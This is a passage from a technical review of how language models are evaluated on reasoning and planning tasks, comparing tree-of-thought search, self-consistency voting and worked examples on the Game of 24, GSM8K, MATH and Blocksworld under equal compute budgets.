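The cost of the chains depends on how the prompt tokens are counted. The 2,200 prompt tokens amount to about five copies of the prompt, since one request to GPT-4 can return many samples. Sel and colleagues instead count the prompt once per chain, which gives 42,100 tokens. Counted this way, 100 chains would cost more than $1.50, about twice as much as the tree search.

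The number of calls also depends on how they are counted. Sel and colleagues put the tree search at 109 calls per game, while the worked example in the previous section came to 295 because it counted each of the three judgments per candidate as a separate call. Counting the three judgments as one call also gives 109.

The budgets in the original comparison were therefore only roughly equal, and only by some measures. Spending the same amount of money would have allowed about 157 chains instead of 100. The extra chains seem unlikely to close a gap of 25 points, since the games still unsolved after 100 chains are mostly those that any one chain is very unlikely to solve, but Yao and colleagues did not report the experiment.

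### Simple voting at an equal budget

Wang and colleagues made the budget the centre of their study. They measured it in calls, in total tokens and in money, where money is a weighted sum:

cost = α₁ × prompt tokens + α₂ × generated tokens

The weights α₁ and α₂ are the prices of the two kinds of token. The researchers prefer total tokens as a general measure because the number of calls is easy to manipulate. To show this, they built a method that had GPT-3.5 write four answers in each call. It looked better than self-consistency when they counted calls, but never beat it at the same number of tokens.

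Their main comparison used 100 questions from each of five datasets, covering mathematics, common-sense questions and questions that combine several facts. They compared self-consistency with more elaborate methods, including multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and respond to each other's answers, and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its failed attempt and tries again. A debate among six copies over three rounds takes 18 calls, so the matching baseline was a self-consistency vote among about 20 independent chains.

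At equal budgets, self-consistency usually matched or beat the elaborate methods. The main exception was HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document, where asking the model to plan first and then taking a vote beat an ordinary vote. Debate seems to do worse because the copies of the model influence each other. Their answers became less varied with each round, while independent chains kept producing new ones. Reflexion clearly beat self-consistency when a checker marked its answers right or wrong, but not when GPT-4 judged its own answers, so the advantage depended on the checker.

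Wang and colleagues tested tree-of-thought only on the Game of 24, using the same 100 games as before. Their results include the score for a single submitted answer and the share of games where any final answer was correct:

| Model | Method | Submitted answer correct | Any answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 chains | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | tree-of-thought, b = 5 | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 chains | 4% | 46% |
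| GPT-3.5 | tree-of-thought, b = 5 | 25% | 35% |

With GPT-4, the tree search did much better than the simpler methods on both measures. The simpler methods levelled off early, so a larger budget would not have closed the gap. Narrower searches did nearly as well or better, scoring 65% with b = 1 and 77% with b = 3. Keeping a second and third candidate in the beam helped in this experiment, but there is no sign that keeping a fourth and fifth did.

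The researchers write that tree-of-thought lagged well behind self-consistency with the weaker model, GPT-3.5, but their figures support this only if a checker picks the answer. When each method had to submit one answer, tree-of-thought scored 25% and self-consistency, which votes among sampled chains, scored 4%. The chains came out ahead when a checker could pick a correct answer from any of the 100 samples, while the tree search had at most five candidates.

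### Why voting fails on hard questions

A checker needs the correct answer to appear only once, while a vote needs it to be the most common answer, which taking more samples can make less likely. On a question with two possible answers, if the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among three samples is right 65% of the time and a vote among five is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 35% and 32%. Wang and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows, accuracy on such a question approaches 100% if the chance of a correct answer is above one half, and zero if it is below.

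With more than two possible answers, voting can succeed even when the chance of a correct answer is below one half. In *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) call a question easy for a method if the correct answer is the single most probable one, and hard if some wrong answer is more probable. They prove that, as the number of sampled answers grows, voting accuracy tends to 100% on easy questions and to zero on hard ones. A 30% chance of a correct answer is therefore enough if no wrong answer has more than 20%, but even 40% is too low if one wrong answer has 50%.

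In the Game of 24, most chains are wrong, so a correct answer can win the vote only if the wrong votes are spread across many different answers. Correct answers can also split the vote, as with plans in Blocksworld, if the program treats (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) as different. In the original experiment, at least one of the 100 chains was correct in 49 games, but voting selected a correct answer in only nine.

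This mathematics also explains why the method that performs best with one sample can lose to another when many are drawn. Liu and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K question where step-back prompting (asking the model to state the relevant principles first) was right 64% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 35% of the time. Chain-of-thought was right only 60% of the time, but its errors were split evenly between two wrong answers, at 20% each.

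| Samples in the vote | Step-back prompting | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 76.9% |

In a comparison of eight prompting methods on six models and six tests of mathematics and science, some elaborate methods led at small budgets. As the budget grew, chain-of-thought with voting usually came out ahead, whether the budget was measured in samples or money. About 80% of the results followed this pattern.

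Tree-of-thought was one of the eight, but in a reduced form in which the model explored several complete lines of reasoning and then picked the most promising. The researchers did not run it at very large budgets. Their result is good evidence against elaborate prompts on questions where a vote works, but it has little bearing on a step-by-step search through a puzzle.

### A search written into one prompt

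Another weakness of the chain-of-thought baseline was that its solved examples showed only the steps that led to 24. Sel and colleagues tried examples that include the dead ends. In the example for 8, 6, 4 and 4, the solver starts with 4 − 4, lists what can follow, gives up and tries other first steps. The solver eventually reaches 8 − 6 = 2, which works because 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The prompt contains five searches of this kind, which the researchers based on their own attempts at the game. GPT-4 then writes a similar search for the new numbers in a single reply.

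This method, Algorithm of Thoughts, solved 71% of the 100 games with one call per game. Sel and colleagues list tree-of-thought at 69% with 109 calls, which matches the rerun by the Princeton group. The single prompt is 5,450 tokens long, but GPT-4 generated only about 1,000 tokens in reply. At 2023 prices, a game cost about $0.22, compared with about $0.75 for tree-of-thought and $0.47 for 100 ordinary chains.

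Without an outside program to keep track of the search, GPT-4 ran out of tokens in nine games. In another seven, it found a solution but kept searching or wrote the final equation incorrectly. Correcting those seven by hand would have raised the score to 78%.

Algorithm of Thoughts is a form of few-shot chain-of-thought with better examples. Its success suggests that much of the gap between 4% and 74% came from exploring alternatives, which GPT-4 could do without a separate program to store the tree. It also means that 4% was a poor estimate of what GPT-4 could do in a single reply. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. GPT-3.5 Turbo initially solved 3% of games with either ordinary chains or written-out searches. After training on 900 examples, it solved 12% with ordinary chains and 63% with written-out searches.

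The evidence from crosswords is weaker. Algorithm of Thoughts got 52% of words right with two calls per puzzle. Sel and colleagues compare this with 46.5% for tree-of-thought, which they say they took from the original paper, but that paper reports 60%. By that figure, Algorithm of Thoughts did worse than tree-of-thought, though it used about 4,800 tokens per puzzle, compared with 118,500 for tree-of-thought by Sel and colleagues' count.

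### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have controlled the budget better, mostly with small models. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, on the Game of 24 and trained a second network to predict whether a partial solution would succeed. The baseline sampled 32 complete chains and returned the one this network rated highest. It solved 54% of games with about 2,500 tokens. A Monte Carlo tree search that used 2,000 to 4,000 tokens solved 84%.

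On GSM8K, the same baseline got 53% and that tree search got 57% at its best-performing budget. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in 2023, with a gain of about 30 points on the puzzle and very little on school mathematics. However, the method, as described, uses the task's own reward whenever the search reaches a finished answer. If that also applied during testing, the search had some help from a checker that the baseline lacked.

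But search does not always do better on puzzles. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained very small models on Sudoku and on CountDown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. For each game, they trained one model on written-out depth-first searches, including the mistakes, and another on correct solutions only. At test time the first model wrote one long search, while the second sampled many separate solutions and a checker picked a correct one if there was one. With equal computation, the long search did worse than sampling on CountDown but better on Sudoku.

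The training searches were part of the problem on CountDown. The model trained on them copied the original algorithm's inefficient search order, while the other model found its own shortcuts. Leaving one intermediate step out of the written searches made the two models perform about equally well. The depth of the puzzles probably also matters. A CountDown solution has three operations, so a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance of getting them all right. The Sudoku boards had about 60 empty cells, and a single early mistake ruins an attempt if the model cannot backtrack.

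For mathematics, the most careful comparison is by Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*. They gave every method 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 generated tokens per problem and used the same trained model to score solutions. Repeated sampling here means writing complete solutions until the budget runs out and returning the highest-scoring one. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three budgets, on the hardest problems in the MATH500 set and on AIME, an American high-school competition.

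| Test | Model | One answer | Repeated sampling | Plain tree search | Budget-aware tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.4% | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-32B | 73.1% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| AIME | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| AIME | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
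| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 26.7% | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Any sensible way of spending more tokens produces most of the improvement over a single answer. Plain Monte Carlo tree search did slightly worse than repeated sampling in five of the six rows. It tends to open new branches late in the search, when too few tokens are left to finish them. The budget-aware version multiplies the exploration term in its selection formula by the remaining share of the budget, so it explores widely at first and then concentrates on finishing its best solutions. It came first in every row, but its lead over repeated sampling was one to four points. The budget leaves out prompt tokens and the scoring model's computation, and counting them could change such a narrow result.

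Miyamoto and colleagues found a much larger gain in physics, where plain tree search averaged 24% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 15% for repeated sampling. But they had no scoring model for physics, so the program scored each partial solution by completing it five times and comparing the results with the reference answer. Because the search relied on reference answers, the result is useful for comparing search algorithms but doesn't show how much tree search would help on questions whose answers are unknown.

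### When a larger budget stops helping

The result of an equal-budget comparison also depends on the budget chosen, because some tree searches cannot use a larger one. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran two existing searches, DPTS and SSDP, on Llama models with limits of 3,000 to 10,000 generated tokens. DPTS is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, while SSDP saves tokens by merging branches whose text seems to have a similar meaning.

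On MATH500 with the 3-billion-parameter model, DPTS produced an answer, right or wrong, to only 29% of problems within 3,000 tokens, because it used those tokens to estimate the value of early steps. With 10,000 tokens it produced an answer to 71%, and its accuracy rose from 23% to 46%.

SSDP reached an answer on 69% of the same problems at the smallest budget, but it used only about 2,000 tokens per problem however many it was allowed. When it merges two branches, it permanently discards one, and eventually it has none left to extend. On GSM8K with the smaller model, this ended 1,308 of the 1,319 searches at the smallest budget, and accuracy stayed at about 23% to 25% at every budget. SSDP may have treated different arguments as duplicates. Mahila and colleagues did not include a chain-of-thought baseline, so their results show how the two searches scale but not whether either was worth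 using instead of chain-of-thought.

More tokens can even make a search slightly worse. In experiments by Ugadiarov and colleagues, the standard search's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.9% on the Game of 24 at the largest budget, and from 56.7% to 53.6% on GSM8K. The search had used most of the extra effort on a few candidates that looked good early, then chose the most visited one. Ugadiarov and colleagues changed the selection rule so that the program divides its effort equally among the candidates, drops the worse half and repeats. With eight candidates and 24 trial continuations, each candidate gets one trial in the first round, the best four get two more each, and the best two get another four each. With this rule, accuracy rose with the budget on both tests, to 85.3% and 58.4%.

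A similar question for reasoning models is whether to spend the budget on one long chain or several shorter ones. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen3-8B 24,000 thinking tokens for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. A single attempt with the whole budget solved 20 problems. Three attempts of 8,000 tokens followed by a vote solved 19. Three attempts of 6,000 tokens, plus a final 6,000-token call that combined them into one answer, solved 24. Combining attempts this way also beat a single long attempt with Qwen3-4B but made no difference with a third model. With only 30 problems, a gap of four could be luck.

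## What do worked examples and chain-of-thought add on planning problems?

The Game of 24 takes three steps, and the model only has to keep track of a few numbers. A Blocksworld plan can take 16 actions, and a single illegal action makes it fail. A solved example in the prompt could help with such a problem in several ways:

| Effect | What the example provides | How an evaluator can detect it |
|---|---|---|
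| Output format | a way of writing the answer that the scoring program can read | the gain disappears when the scoring program accepts other formats |
| Rules | which actions are legal and what they do | the gain shrinks when the prompt states all the rules |
| Solution procedure | a way to choose the next action | the gain carries over to bigger problems than the ones in the examples |

All three effects raise the score, but only the solution procedure concerns how to plan. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, from models that did not reason at length by default. Those models' scores are out of date, but the experiments still help to separate the effects.

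### PlanBench with and without an example

Every PlanBench prompt begins with a list of the actions and restrictions in plain English, so a worked example adds little information about the rules. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 PlanBench Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. One prompt had no example, and another had one solved problem with its plan. A chain-of-thought prompt annotated each action in the example with the state before it, the reason it was legal and the state after it.

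They also disguised the problems by changing the words. In one version, "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". In another, random strings replaced the names. The rules stayed the same, so the changes make no difference to a conventional planning program.

| Problems GPT-4 solved, out of 600 | No example | One example | One example with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blocksworld | 210 | 206 | 214 |
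| Misleading words | 1 | 26 | 54 |
| Random strings | 0 | 12 | not tested |

GPT-4 solved about 35% of ordinary Blocksworld problems whichever prompt it was given, while 39 of 50 people (78%) found a valid plan after seeing one example. On problems with misleading words, GPT-4 solved almost none without an example. The annotated example helped most, raising the share solved to 9%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning from the rules.

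They also rescored the ordinary plans more leniently, ignoring every action's preconditions and letting facts stay true even when an action should have made them false. About 39% of the plans still did not reach the goal. So besides making illegal moves, GPT-4 often failed to choose the actions the goal required.

Feedback from a checker helped much more than examples did. GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems it had previously failed when a program pointed out its errors and it had up to 15 rounds to correct them. When the problems used misleading words, it solved only 5 of 50.

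An example can also raise the score by containing the answer. In one PlanBench task, the example is the test problem itself with the goal conditions in a different order. InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, solved 7% of problems when the example was a different problem and 78% when it was the reordered one. GPT-4 went from 34% to 77%. An evaluator who picks the most similar examples available may therefore be measuring copying.

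### When an example lowers the score

A year later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran the same 600 problems on ten models. Eight of them did worse with an example than without one, although two of the drops were only four problems. These are some of the larger changes, along with the two models that improved:

| Model | Solved with no example | Solved with one example |
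|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 76 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 68 |

The example also changed the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third without an example and first with one.

The experiment does not show why the scores dropped. One possibility is that a chat model with no example works through the problem before giving its plan. An example that contains only a plan may teach the model the format but lead it to answer immediately, without that reasoning. Learning the format could also have helped Gemini 1 Pro, which jumped from 3 to 68.

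When the problems used misleading words, every model in this group scored below 5% under both prompts. Giving GPT-4 a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms raised its score only to 10%. In a separate test by the same researchers, the reasoning model o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems.

### Teaching a procedure for building towers

A single example might not be enough to teach a model to plan, so Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, wrote prompts that explained how to solve the problem. They tested these prompts on a much easier kind of Blocksworld, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The examples showed how to build towers of two or three blocks, and the test problems had three to 20 blocks.

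The prompts ranged from very general to very specific. The most general was "Let's think step by step". The next used the 2023 experiment's state-tracking annotations, which could apply to any planning problem with formal rules. A third explained a method that solves any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then rebuilding the towers. This method's plans are never more than twice as long as necessary. A fourth explained only how to build one tower from blocks on the table. The researchers also included solved examples without any explanation.

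| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| General Blocksworld examples, plans only | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Examples with state tracking | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of taking apart and rebuilding | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Tower examples, plans only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
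| Tower examples with steps | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

These are averages over 261 problems of different sizes. Under every prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, and chain-of-thought stopped helping beyond a few blocks. Someone who understood the instructions could build a tower of 20 blocks the same way as a tower of three. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns that worked only on very similar problems, rather than learning a general procedure from the examples.

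The decline with size is good evidence for this conclusion. The figures fit less well with the other claim, that only the most specific prompt came close to the best result. GPT-4 reached 51% with the prompt for all of Blocksworld, not far below its 59% with the tower prompt, and the Blocksworld prompt was the best one for Claude 3 Opus. The difference between prompts more likely depends on whether the examples explain how to choose the next action. Examples that track the state show why an action is legal but not why it is the right one, and the tracking added almost nothing.

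When the answer was chosen by a vote among five sampled plans per problem, GPT-4 Turbo's score with the tower prompt fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude 3 Opus's rose slightly to 26.4%. For most problems, all five plans were different, so the program had to pick one at random.

Stechly and colleagues found similar limits on some simpler tasks. In one, GPT-4 Turbo had to join the last letters of a list of words. It was correct 10% of the time with no example or instruction to reason, 51% with correct worked examples, 48% with examples whose reasoning was incorrect, and 53% when the prompt added only "Let's think step by step". On this task, the benefit came from writing out steps, and the content of the examples hardly mattered. On longer lists, the answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number.

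Another task was to simplify long expressions of single-digit numbers. Every model tested could do each calculation perfectly on its own, but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions. The researchers therefore ruled out an accumulation of small errors and concluded that the model had failed to learn the procedure. This conclusion is too strong, because a model could always calculate 3 + 4 correctly and still simplify the wrong brackets or miscopy the rest of the expression. If it got each complete step right 95% of the time, it would complete 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time.

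### Is a narrow procedure still a capability?

Even if the examples teach only a narrow procedure, an evaluator might still want to know whether the model can follow it. For someone willing to explain how to build a tower, 59% is a more useful estimate of what GPT-4 can do than 4%. Tower examples without steps gave only 9%, so most of the gain came from the steps, which added about 50 points.

However, the person who wrote the prompt had already worked out how to solve the problem, so the 59% measures how well GPT-4 carries out a procedure, while the score without an example measures how well it finds one. An evaluator should include the procedure to learn what an expert user could get out of a model, and leave it out to learn how the model would handle an unfamiliar planning problem. Because accuracy depends so much on the number of blocks, even an expert user needs separate scores for small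 and large problems.

The decline on larger problems also may not be a fixed limit of the model, because examples can present the same procedure well or badly. In *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing two neighbours. The examples had lists of four to six numbers, and the test lists had up to ten. One step in the original examples compared two quantities without first stating their values. Adding those values improved accuracy by more than 20% in many cases. Adding dead ends to the examples made an even bigger difference in Sel and colleagues' prompt for the Game of 24.

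Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, dispute the claim that language models cannot generalise their plans in Blocksworld. After they fine-tuned a small Gemini 1.0 model on optimal plans, it solved 96% of problems with three to seven blocks, 93% with eight or nine, and 67% in a set with eight to 20. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this does not contradict what Stechly and colleagues found about prompts. But the result suggests that a model's failure to learn a procedure from a few examples is weak evidence that it cannot learn the procedure at all.

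### Trips, meetings and calendars

Everyday planning problems often leave some rules unstated, so a model can learn more from solved examples. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a test from Google DeepMind, contains 3,600 such problems in ordinary English. The model has to arrange a trip through several European cities, meet as many friends as possible in one day, or find a time for a work meeting. The prompt supplies the flight connections, travel times or calendars, and for most models in the original experiment it also included five solved examples. A program compares the model's plan with a reference solution.

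| Model, with five examples | Trips | Meetings | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4 | 31.1% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 39.1% | 48.9% |

Even with five examples, GPT-4o often ignored the flight connections and travel dates, which explains its very low score on trips. All five models scored below 5% on trips with ten cities.

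One of the published trip problems asks for four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik on a 14-day trip, but those add up to 16 days. The problem has a solution only if the day of a flight counts as a day in both cities. The traveller can then spend days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, days 7 to 10 in London and days 10 to 14 in Bucharest. The question does not mention this convention, but a solved example would make it clear. A model that plans well but counts the days differently would get the problem wrong.

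Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of examples, testing on a fifth of the problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2.7% of trips with one example and 39.9% with 800, which took up about 355,000 tokens. With five examples, it solved 34.8% of the full set. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the first few examples, as one would expect if the model mainly learned the format and the unstated rules from them. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with 20 examples and got worse with more.

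Results on formal planning problems were just as mixed. In Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% of problems with one example and 48% with 40, but did no better with more. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and reached 43% with 200 examples. In PlanBench, GPT-4 Turbo solved 23% of the same kind of problem with a single example. Bohnet and colleagues used some larger problems, which may account for part of the difference. They also describe their prompts as solved examples followed by the test problem, while PlanBench's prompts list the rules first. If the model had to learn the rules mainly from the examples, that would help explain why one was not enough.

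Bohnet and colleagues found that easy examples prepared models for hard problems better than hard examples did. Zheng and colleagues tested this on trip planning, comparing examples that had two fewer cities than the test problem with examples that had two more. The easier examples mostly worked better, but for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the harder ones worked better on trips with five to eight cities.

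By 2026 these problems were no longer difficult for the strongest models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had saturated NATURAL PLAN, so its scores no longer distinguished them. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 88% on calendars, 24% on meetings and only 2% on trips. GPT-5-mini is unlikely to be much worse at planning trips than GPT-4 was in 2024, so differences in prompting or scoring probably explain some of the gap between their scores.

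### Do newer models still need examples?

Worked examples mostly don't help on mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested a range of downloadable models on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. They instructed the models in every prompt to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. Most of the stronger models did at least as well without examples once the researchers corrected a scoring error. The scoring program had been taking the last number in the reply, which was not always the one in the box, and this had made examples seem to help on GSM8K.

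They then damaged the examples to see what the models were using. Replacing half of the text with "XXX" made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-72B's results. Some older and smaller models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, improved with good examples even after the scoring correction, so the examples seem to have helped these models with the reasoning itself.

These results may not carry over to planning problems with unfamiliar rules, since the stronger models had already learned a lot of mathematics in training. Examples can also mislead models. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that, on the Game of 24, leading models copied the style of chain-of-thought examples but often failed to find a correct solution.

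### Where written steps help

The value of written steps also depends on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct prompting from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

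Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, gave a similar result. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, up to 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. Adding solved examples did little to change where chain-of-thought helped.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues divided problems into two stages. The model first turned the question into a short computer program or a set of logical formulas, and then either the model or ordinary software worked out the answer. The model did much better when it worked in written steps than when it answered immediately, but the software usually did better still. Chain-of-thought therefore helped mainly with carrying out calculations and keeping track of the results.

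Sprague and colleagues call the first stage "planning", by which they mean translating a question into formal terms rather than finding a sequence of actions. Their experiments hardly covered long plans, but the finding helps explain the Blocksworld results. Written steps can help a model track which blocks are clear without necessarily helping it choose which block to move.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* tested models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about eight planning skills. Its chain-of-thought condition, which also turned on thinking mode, improved performance on questions about which actions are legal, what state an action leads to and whether a plan works. It helped much less on questions about whether a state is reachable or which facts must become true in every successful plan.

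The researchers also tried a chain-of-thought prompt with specific instructions to consider reachability and the path as a whole. On the questions it was meant to help with, it improved the results of most Qwen models but worsened those of all three Gemma 4 models. The effect also varied within the Granite 3.3 family, where the prompt raised the smaller model's score by 7.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 2.3.

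## What does tree search add on planning problems?

Tree search should suit planning problems, because a single illegal action spoils a plan and the search program can go back when a path fails. Experiments from 2023 to 2026 report large gains over asking the model for a complete plan. However, some search programs leave almost everything to the model, while others supply the legal actions.

### Blocksworld and Logistics with Qwen3

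*Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Hamm and Ajanovic, 2026) tested Qwen3 14B, a fairly small downloadable model, on 50 Blocksworld problems. When asked for a complete plan, the model solved 3 problems with thinking mode off and 23 with it on.

They then used the same model in a depth-first search. The model proposed two next steps at each state, and the search went at most eight steps deep, which allows up to 256 complete paths. Unlike Yao and colleagues' searches, the basic version had no evaluator to rate partial plans.

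At first the search solved no problems. The model often tried to pick up a block that sat on another block, although the rules require it to unstack the block instead. Hamm and Ajanovic added an example of this distinction to the prompt and adjusted the wording, and the search started to work. They also ran it on Logistics, an old planning domain in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages across several cities, changing only the description of the rules.

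| Qwen3 14B | Blocksworld solved | Tokens per problem | Logistics solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plan, thinking off | 3 of 50 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Complete plan, thinking on | 23 of 50 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Tree search, thinking off | 7 of 50 | 231,000 | 24 of 50 | 101,000 |
| Tree search, thinking on | 47 of 50 | 330,000 | 47 of 50 | 69,000 |
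| Tree search with pruning, thinking off | 5 of 50 | 146,000 | 19 of 50 | 12,000 |
| Tree search with pruning, thinking on | 42 of 50 | 18,000 | 48 of 50 | 9,000 |

The rise from 23 to 47 is large, but the two results may not be directly comparable. Hamm and Ajanovic restricted the search to problems with plans of eight steps or fewer to keep it manageable. They do not say whether the direct test had the same limit or whether its prompt included the extra example. The Logistics results have no direct baseline, so they show that the search works in a second domain but not how much it adds.

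Even if the problems were the same, much of the search's success could come from one well-chosen extra example in the prompt and from letting the model think before every action, rather than from branching. In a separate test of single steps, with thinking on and that example included, Qwen3 named a legal next action in all 50 cases and the best one in 46. At that rate, the model would pick the best action eight times in a row about 51% of the time (0.92⁸) without branching, and shorter plans would succeed more often. Before Hamm and Ajanovic added the example, it chose the best action in 34 cases, which would lower the eight-step figure to about 5%. Running the search with one proposal per state would test how much branching contributes.

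Another useful control would be repeated attempts at the whole plan. The 330,000 tokens would allow 33 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If each attempt had a 46% chance of solving any given problem, five attempts and a checker would solve about 95% of them. The chance surely varies between problems, as it did in the Game of 24, so the real figure would be lower.

The paper also has some errors in its numbers. The text gives 11 of 50 for the Blocksworld search with thinking off, but the results table gives 7. The baseline numbers for breadth-first search on Blocksworld are identical to those in the table for a mathematics test, which suggests a copying mistake. The depth-first results above are more reliable.

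OpenAI's GPT-5 solved every Blocksworld problem from a direct request, so problems this easy cannot show whether tree search would help stronger models.

### Removing repeated states

The pruning in the table comes from an idea in classical planning called novelty. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of facts that are true together in it but were never true together in an earlier state. For example, suppose some earlier states had block A on the table and others had block B on C, but none had both. If a new state has both facts, and no fact in it is new on its own, its novelty is 2. A planner that keeps only states with a novelty of 1 would drop it.

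Instead of calculating this number, Hamm and Ajanovic gave the model a list of earlier states and asked whether the new one was novel, yes or no. With thinking on, the model was right in all 50 test cases, but most of the states it had to reject were exact duplicates. When they tested it only on non-duplicate states that still lacked enough novelty, it was right at most once in 50, so in practice it was removing duplicates.

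Pruning was still useful on Blocksworld with thinking on, where it cut the tokens per problem from 330,000 to 18,000 and lost five of the 47 solutions. But with thinking off and separate calls for the action and the resulting state, pruning raised token use from 438,000 to more than a million and reduced the number of problems solved by two.

In this experiment, the score depends heavily on the model, which proposes the actions and keeps track of the blocks. The program lets the model keep trying, and a person supplied the example that made the search work.

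### A search program that knows the rules

RAP, a Monte Carlo tree search by Hao and colleagues, was an early success on planning problems in 2023. They tested it with Meta's LLaMA-33B on 201 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, and grouped the problems by the length of the shortest plan.

| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
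| LLaMA-33B, best of ten plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

RAP with 20 iterations solved 64% of the problems overall, compared with 48% for GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one RAP used. Hao and colleagues call the single-plan baseline chain-of-thought because a plan is a series of steps. But its four solved examples contain only plans, without reasoning, so it is few-shot direct prompting. The best-of-ten comparison is uneven because one iteration of RAP can take many model calls.

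RAP's program also helps by listing the legal actions and rewarding states that meet more of the goal's conditions. When a state meets all of them, the program adds a very large reward so that the search selects the plan that reached it. The rest of the reward comes from the probability that LLaMA-33B assigns to each action.

The model's guidance matters more when the plan is longer. Hao and colleagues estimate that a six-action problem can have as many as 5⁶ possible sequences, or about 15,600, while a two-action problem has at most 25. A search that knows the legal actions and can recognise the goal could try most of those 25 without a model, so we can infer little about LLaMA-33B from the score of 100%. With six actions, 20 iterations cover only a small part of the tree, so the search needs guidance. Hao and colleagues found that the model's action probabilities were essential in Blocksworld,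 so the model did contribute. A search with the same rewards but random action probabilities would be a good baseline for measuring that contribution.

On a larger set of problems with plans of up to 12 actions, RAP using Llama 2 70B solved 51% with randomly chosen examples, compared with 5% for a single plan. When the examples had plans of the same length as the shortest solution to the test problem, the scores rose to 65% and 8%. Choosing examples this way normally requires solving the problem first, so 51% is the better estimate of performance on new problems.

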